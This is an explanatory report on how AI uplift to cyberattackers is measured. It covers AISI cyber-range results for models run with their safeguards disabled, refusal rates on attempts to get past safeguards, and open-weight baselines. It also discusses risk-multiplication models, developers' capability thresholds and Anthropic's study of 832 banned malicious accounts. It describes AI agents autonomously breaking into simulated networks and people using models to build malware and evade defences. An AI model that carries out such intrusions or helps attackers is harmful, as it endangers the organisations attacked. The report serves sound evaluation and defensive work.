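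Even a success rate of 3 in 10 would be a large gain for a novice on an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. Running Opus 4.6 on this range with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85. An attacker who can afford ten runs needs only one to work, as long as nobody notices the failed ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its third range, Zero Energy, to be harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the agent to find, and its protections are much stronger. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months.

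AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the previously unsolved range in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (about 20 expert hours) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
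| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate on this range is probably above 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

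Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one. Without an estimate of how long a human team would need to break into Zero Energy, the result can't be converted into expert time saved, unlike the result on The Last Ones, which roughly can.

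AISI was struck that the two models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that can only apply known techniques mostly helps people who don't know them. If AISI's finding holds up elsewhere, agents might also help state teams by doing original research.

The test conditions affect how far the result applies to real companies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in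 the network.

Because of that mistake, the test shows little about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after the first break-in, but by design. All three ranges therefore mostly measure what an intruder can do once inside. That stage was the bottleneck for the professional testers in Yu and colleagues' trial, so it is useful to measure, but a novice would still have to break in first.

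*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from the technical report. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security fixes released since September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that large companies accumulate. Some of these limits made the attack easier, but others probably made it harder, because intruders often get in through old systems and careless users.

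AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better set-up, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. That floor applies to the test environment, and real attackers could do worse if they have to deal with safeguards and defenders. Zorz also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so this has to be inferred.

### With and without safeguards

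Testing a model with its safeguards off is useful because safeguards sometimes fail, and evaluators want to know how bad a failure would be. An open-weight model of similar ability may also come out later, with safeguards that anyone can remove. But these tests measure what a person could do with an unprotected copy, which most people can't get.

OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader help with security work. A more permissive version is available only to approved users, whose activity the company still monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's own set of attempts to get past the safeguards.

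The public version's success rate on Zero Energy can't be reliably estimated by multiplying these figures by the range results, which would give 8.5%, because a run on a range involves many steps and refusals at a few important ones might stop it completely. A determined attacker may also be better at getting past safeguards than OpenAI's test requests were, though accounts that look risky face stricter limits. The only safe conclusion is that the public version's uplift for a would-be intruder lies between zero and what the unprotected model achieved. It is probably nearer zero for someone without much skill or patience.

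"Critical" is the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. One way a model can reach it is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level. The rating describes capability, but the decision to release also depends on how well the safeguards work, so a company can call a model both extremely capable and safe to release without contradicting itself.

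*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI, however, also describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra got through it every time. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, Zero Energy had a missing protection and older software, and the model had an accidental head start. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed, but AISI's planned retest from outside the network should partly answer this.

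### Saturation and the token budget

When models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are too close to show which is more capable. Evaluators call this saturation, and it hides uplift just as overly easy tasks do in a human trial.

In Irregular's simulations of network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. These scores are close, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

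In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that by late 2025 his company considered public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells testing by AI agents, so he has an interest in saying this, but RAND and AISI have reached similar conclusions about their own tests. Slater wants tests that also measure how much effort or money an attack takes. That would help, because two models that both succeed every time can still differ in cost, as the two Astra models did.

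Another remedy is to replace old questions with new ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learnt about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, its perfect score on the old version was a poor guide to how it would do with newly discovered flaws.

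AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps its time horizons measurable. Without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. A fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but it understates what they can do. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from more tokens, so the limit also understates the gap between old and new models.

Zero Energy shows how much the token limit matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, after roughly $6 of spending, probably with a score of zero. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones and thinks results would keep improving beyond that. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy apply only to the budget and instructions it had, and AISI accepts that it might have succeeded with more.

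A fixed, low budget is suitable for tracking progress, but the budget for estimating uplift should be whatever an attacker would be willing to spend. A curious teenager might stop at $20, but a criminal who expects a large ransom has no reason to stop at $168, and a state team could spend thousands of times as much.

### How open-weight models move the baseline

These tests also help estimate the marginal uplift of a closed model. An open-weight model is often the best alternative for an attacker who can't get access to the most advanced closed models or can't get past their safeguards.

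AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models in the summer of 2026. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. GLM-5.2 was therefore 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

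The same lead in months means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its US counterpart assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

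Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October and free to download since November, did much better than its predecessor. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports tests on three new ranges with stronger protections than The Last Ones. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a tightly restricted model that Anthropic released in June. AISI concludes that freely downloadable models have become more capable but still lag by roughly the same number of months.

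Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never quite did. Differences this small could be due to chance. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi as released refused none of the tasks, whereas AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards to test it.

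Mythos 5 now gives an attacker who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro about zero marginal uplift on attacks like Doing Life. In June, before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed, the uplift was probably well above zero. It can fall like this without any change to Mythos 5. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 presumably prevented more harm in the summer than they do now, at least for attacks of this kind.

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most advanced closed models, solved the Zero Energy range every time, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. For someone who could get GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, its marginal uplift over the best open-weight model on that range is close to 100 percentage points. Restricting it is therefore very useful at the moment. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, the restriction may be much less useful by the middle of 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight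 models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

One closed model can also serve as a baseline for another. According to Epoch AI, a research group, some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. If they are right, withholding Mythos Preview limited attackers less than it appeared to. However, GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and the newer version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones.

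Price also affects the baseline. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. The low price is less of an advantage in long attacks, because DeepSeek didn't get very far on The Last Ones. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. The cheaper model may well be more useful to an attacker who wants to do something simple many times.

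Compared with internet search alone, Kimi K3.1 Pro helps a novice far more than GLM-5.2 did in June, and nobody can withdraw the model. According to AISI, defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months in which they can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone.

### Why active defenders matter

None of these ranges had people trying to stop the attack. An agent could fail repeatedly for many hours without anyone shutting it out, whereas in a well-run company repeated failures set off alarms.

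Defenders could change these results a good deal, because an agent's speed could then decide whether its attack works. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An agent that needs 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run, would finish about 45% of the time. One that needs 42.6 hours, like GPT-6 Astra, would finish about 11% of the time. Both score 100% in the range, where there are no defenders.

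Real agents might do better or worse than this. They could learn to be quieter, which would probably make them slower. GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and finding flaws, but it was hardly better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51% in Irregular's evasion tests. If that pattern is general, tests without defenders will overstate how much new models add against organisations that watch their networks closely, though they may be about right for the many that don't.

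Defenders can use AI as well. A test that gives it only to the attacker measures uplift against a defender who hasn't adapted. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their retest and call for tests in which people detect and counter the attack, although these cost much more and the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. The most informative test would run the same attack against the same team twice, once with AI for the attacker only and once with AI for both sides.

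## From test results to estimates of harm

A test score shows what an AI model can do. A company deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much damage people would do with it, which also depends on how many attackers would use it, how often, against whom, and what they would have done anyway. Several research groups have tried to estimate these quantities. Their methods help show which ones matter most, but the estimates of total harm still rest largely on expert guesses.

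### What a test score leaves out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into three parts: identifying a way to cause harm, estimating how often people will use it, and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covers the first part and some of the second, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. But attackers also care whether the tool saves money, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use and gets past defences. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much damage each attack would do.

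Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people. ChatGPT could write fluent phishing emails from November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another group's count dropped suddenly that year, apparently because a service offering free web addresses had shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held scammers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of how convincing an AI's emails are may have measured the wrong skill. The counts are weak evidence, though, because criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

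Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chat assistant, and tested three leading models of the time on them. The models answered at least 90% of the questions but got only 33% to 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques without cutting costs much or enabling a complete beginner to carry out a whole attack.

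By the same criteria, agents now deserve a higher rating. In early 2025, building an agent often took custom software and a lot of skill. In RAND's retest, an ordinary coding agent solved every challenge cheaply.

Newer tests have also met some of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's requests. Aguirre and colleagues' human trial provides a comparison with what people can do without AI, and AISI now publishes cost figures for its cyber ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes the tasks more realistic by linking a website break-in to what follows inside the network and by including defensive software on the machines under attack.

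The newer tests reveal much less about adoption and damage. A range can't show how many criminals will start using agents, or what a break-in will cost a hospital. *CyberDualEval* (2026) addresses a small part of this gap by measuring how much more work it would take to turn a model's answer into something harmful.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend thinking about adoption and impact before building a test, so that researchers don't spend years on skills that attackers will never use. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which skills those are. Agents quickly outgrew the "moderate" rating, which is a reason to test broadly.

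### Finding the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into stages, identify which ones take a lot of work and money, and then test whether AI reduces the amount needed. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on past incidents, and chose seven common types of attack. To identify the demanding stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how much work and money a typical Google security expert without AI would need to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks since 2010. They counted any stage that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

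On average, weaponisation (preparing the means of attack) took 36% of the resources, reconnaissance took 19%, and installation took only 3%. If AI removed the need for resources at one stage and changed nothing else, the attacker would therefore save more than a third of the total at weaponisation but almost nothing at installation.

These shares are rough. Only one expert made estimates for six of the thirteen attacks. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. A novice would also struggle with different stages than a Google expert would.

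A cheap stage can still hold attackers back if they often fail at it, so success rates matter as well as costs. Suppose an attack has three stages, with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If AI raises one of the easy stages from 0.9 to 1, that chance rises to 0.09, a relative increase of 11%. If AI instead raises the hard stage from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance doubles to 0.162. Both changes add 10 percentage points to one stage, so a benchmark that averaged success rates across the stages would score them the same.

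Bottlenecks can also disappear. If AI raised the chance of success at the hard stage to 0.9, the attack would succeed 73% of the time, and further help at any one stage would add little. Defenders, by contrast, can work on whichever stage is easiest to protect, because halving the attacker's chance at any stage halves the overall chance.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused great damage in 2017. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the hard part is developing an exploit powerful enough to spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything, and they build their whole risk estimate around that bottleneck.

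Cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated what would happen if AI made this ability widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small. Because the estimates assume that AI provides the ability, they are a reason to test models for it, but not evidence that any model has it.

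### Multiplying four factors

Total damage also depends on how many attacks there are. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models that estimate the harm in a year by multiplying the four factors into which they divide risk:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An invented example shows how this works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
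|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1.0 |
| Expected harm in a year | $50 million | $99 million | 1.98 |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but expected harm nearly doubles because the increases multiply. Most of the rise comes from the number of attacks. A trial that measured only success rates would need about 31,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 5% to 5.5%.

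Each of the nine models combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attacks range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a top state team spying on a government. Several involve ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. For each model, Murray and colleagues first used incident data and expert advice to estimate what the four factors would be if attackers had no useful AI. They calculated the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each necessary MITRE ATT&CK tactic.

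Murray and colleagues then connected these factors to test scores, using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate what the factor would be if an AI could solve that task and all the easier ones.

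Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from their ranges and multiplied them, which produced a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while role-playing five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

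Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases, and skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state team, estimated harm fell. Part of Claude's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder capable attackers. But Murray and colleagues trace some of the fall to a flaw in the method. Claude often gave a narrower range than the baseline range, leaving out rare but very large losses. This lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

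In the scenario that both humans and the AI assessed, their estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the AI's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The human estimates weren't obviously reliable either. One person's figure for attacks with AI help was a third of the baseline, which they seem to have overlooked.

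Because the factors are multiplied together, so are their errors. In the invented example, if the multipliers for attackers, attempts and success were each 30% higher, the total would be 4.35 instead of 1.98. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts see where their estimates differ. This is a reasonable defence, because experts who disagree about the number of attackers can look for evidence. If they argue only about whether uplift is "significant", they may never find out why they disagree.

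The results are also out of date. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Murray and colleagues also made significantly higher estimates for an AI that reliably solves everything on both benchmarks. For the factors that depend on Cybench, those estimates probably now fit current AI better.

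### Where the multiplication can go wrong

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's stages gives the overall success rate only if each rate is the chance of success for attackers who have passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all companies have poor protection, and attackers pass each of two stages there 90% of the time. The other half have good protection, and attackers pass each stage there 10% of the time. The average success rate for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The true overall rate is 41%, because attackers who pass the first stage are mostly in companies with poor protection, where the second stage is easy too.

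Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. This is hard to do mentally, especially for a step like lateral movement, which may happen several times in one attack. Their models also treat each step as a complete success or a complete failure, but an attacker might get in and set off an alarm, which makes all later steps harder. Ignoring the connections between steps can therefore make an estimate too low or too high.

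Attackers can also switch methods. Suppose a gang gets in 10% of the time with stolen passwords and would get in only 2% of the time through software flaws. AI doesn't help with stolen passwords, but it raises the success rate through software flaws to 20%. A risk model that covers only stolen passwords would show no uplift, yet the gang would switch to software flaws and double its success rate.

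Adding up several risk models can instead overstate the total harm. If the gang gives up on passwords, its new attacks partly replace the old ones, so they shouldn't all be counted as extra harm. Criminals do change methods. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group, Cl0p, that used to both lock and steal its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it.

### What defenders gain

Murray and colleagues make two choices that push their estimates up. They leave out any improvement in defences, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, because determined people could still get round the safeguards.

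Defenders' gains from AI could offset attackers' gains. In the invented example, if defenders' AI halved the chance that an attack succeeds, the total multiplier would fall from 1.98 to 0.99, and AI would have almost no net effect on harm. Defenders could also reduce the harm from each successful attack, for example by noticing break-ins sooner or restoring systems faster.

These gains are unlikely to be evenly spread. A large bank can have an AI search its software for flaws and then fix what it finds. A small clinic may have to wait for its suppliers to fix their products, while attackers use similar AI to look for the same flaws. A multiplier of 0.99 for the whole economy could therefore reflect fewer successful attacks on banks but more on clinics.

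The Frontier Model Forum says that developers must weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess a model. The relevant comparison is between releasing the model and withholding it, which also keeps it from defenders. Giving it to approved defenders first may be better than either, if they use the extra time to fix vulnerabilities.

### How developers set thresholds

Since estimates of harm are so uncertain, most AI developers base their safety policies on capabilities. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. If tests suggest that a model can do it, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. The Forum says that a threshold based on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. It says that a threshold based on risk itself would be the most direct,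 but is difficult to apply reliably.

According to the Forum, companies' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. As of January 2026, the thresholds included the following.

| Company | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
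| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (one of three) | Break into a well-protected company network automatically |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new strategies against well-protected targets |

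Anthropic also had a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that the company dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 but still tests for cyber abilities.

The Forum recommends bottleneck assessments for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. These test whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw or moving through a network. The Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence, but it is unclear how much is enough. The companies also have no shared definition of "significant", so two developers could reach different decisions from the same results without breaking their own rules.

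OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

They try to put the thresholds on a common scale by converting them into dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that the developer of a model able to complete a multi-stage attack would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them to keep the added cost from exceeding $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year. Nearly all the other numbers are their own assumptions, so the 1.5% is only illustrative. The conclusion that a public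 release would add more than $1 billion is more reliable, since even the lowest estimate of cybercrime costs gives about $13 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Developers would add safeguards once the confidence interval for a model's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, excluded zero. The interval is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering safeguards, but it wouldn't, because the type they chose excludes zero after any success (for one success in ten attempts, it starts at about 0.25%).

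Some developers now act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach "High". Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below the company's critical level.

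In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical. This is a much lower bar than showing that it had, which makes sense when the tests are so uncertain and a mistake could do great harm. Within two weeks, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

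## What recorded attacks show about the gain to attackers

Researchers use trials, cyber ranges and risk models to predict what AI will do for attackers. By December 2026 there were also real attacks to compare these predictions with. The record of those attacks is incomplete because nobody sees a whole attack, and each observer misses different parts.

### Where the evidence comes from

AI developers log what people ask their models to do. These logs can cover an attacker's requests in great detail, but they often end before the attack begins, and someone who asks for malicious software may never use it. Each developer also sees only the use of its own product, so if someone plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company has an incomplete record. If that person then runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no developer sees that part. Developers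 can also report only the misuse they catch, so their reports probably leave out careful attackers.

Forensic investigators reconstruct an attack from traces on the victim's systems. They learn what the attacker did, but often not how the attacker prepared. A script or deceptive email written by AI can look like one written by a person. An AI agent is easier to recognise because it works faster than a person and tries more things. Investigators will therefore tend to miss help from chat assistants and find help from agents.

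People on criminal forums advertise, compare and complain about AI tools. Their posts are useful for learning what criminals want and will pay for. But sellers exaggerate, some of the products are probably scams, and a capable group has little reason to discuss its methods in front of strangers.

Official incident reports cover a wider range of victims. The incident team at the UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Of these, 337 needed its support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant. These counts depend on victims noticing an attack and choosing to report it, and a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

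The sources also overlap. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, takes its examples of AI attacks from industry reporting. A case that appears in a company's blog, a news story and a government report may therefore be only one piece of evidence. Security firms sell protection, and AI developers want to show that they catch misuse, so the cases they publish may be accurate but not typical.

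None of these sources can show what the attacker would have done without AI, because nobody can rerun a recorded attack without it. Researchers could compare attackers who use AI with those who don't, but early adopters may already be more skilled or more ambitious. They could also compare attacks before and after a model's release, but defences, software and criminals' habits change over the same period. A controlled trial avoids these problems by assigning AI at random, but researchers can't do that with real criminals.

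### The 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an unusually detailed study of its own logs. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably over-represents people who used the model heavily.

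For each account, the team wrote a summary of the activity and matched the techniques in it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue. The median account used the model for 16 techniques.

The model helped mostly with preparation. Of the accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software, and 84% used it to evade defences in some way. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving between systems inside a network).

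Low use doesn't necessarily mean low uplift, because the logs show what attackers asked for, and people don't always ask for help where it would be most useful. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with an agent gained most when crossing into the internal networks. Perhaps few of the banned users got far enough into a network to need help there, or perhaps they preferred their usual tools.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. They chose not to multiply the ratings, as risk formulas often do, because a single zero would then make the whole score zero. In an invented example where each rating goes up to 10, a user with obvious criminal intent (9) gets a lot of help with working malware (8), but there is no sign of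 a victim (0). Multiplying would give zero, but adding gives 17 out of 30, so the case still gets attention.

This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But the score doesn't measure uplift, because only the middle of its three parts concerns what the model contributed. A state hacker with an important target could score highly on the other two while learning almost nothing from the model. Even the middle part is judged from logs, without a comparison to an attacker who lacked the model. Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed.

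The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say this suggests that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), more cautiously describes the evidence as "consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening.

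Lateral movement can't explain why most of the accounts at medium risk or above were in those categories. At least 278 of the 832 accounts were at medium risk or above, regardless of how the 832 were split between the two halves of the year. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, so even if all of them were in this group, they would make up less than a fifth of it.

### How much of the rise is real

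Better detection of riskier attackers could produce the same rise without any change in the attackers. Suppose 100 riskier and 100 less risky attackers use the model in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 30 of the riskier ones and 60 of the others, so the riskier ones make up 33% of the bans. In the second half, it catches 76 of the riskier ones and again 60 of the others, so their share rises to 56%.

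Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For that to explain the whole change, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier users in half a year, while getting no better at catching the rest. That seems a large improvement, but it is possible. Attackers who use agents generate a lot of activity, which may make them easier to catch, and 80% of the accounts in the study used Claude Code.

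The scoring method could also make a modest change look large. The 33% and 56% are the shares of accounts that scored above a cut-off, and many accounts may sit close to it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising every score by about 6 points would move the share from 33% to 56%. The average score was 46.8, so a rise of that size would be noticeable but modest.

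The accounts' activity changed less than the headline suggests. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Looking for user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and automatically copying data out rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and developing tools and malware fell by 12%. These changes point towards more work inside networks. They are better evidence of a real shift than the risk categories because they don't depend on a cut-off, though they could partly reflect which accounts Anthropic caught.

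Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. Accounts that used the model for it scored about 10 points higher than the rest. But they also say that lateral movement is among the activities weighted most heavily in their risk score, so the finding may be partly circular. They checked whether technical skill caused the same problem by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts barely changed. The same check for lateral movement would be useful.

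One could separate the explanations by looking only at the accounts that Anthropic's March 2025 detection methods would have caught, and checking whether their scores still rose over the year. Based on the published figures, some real movement towards riskier uses seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

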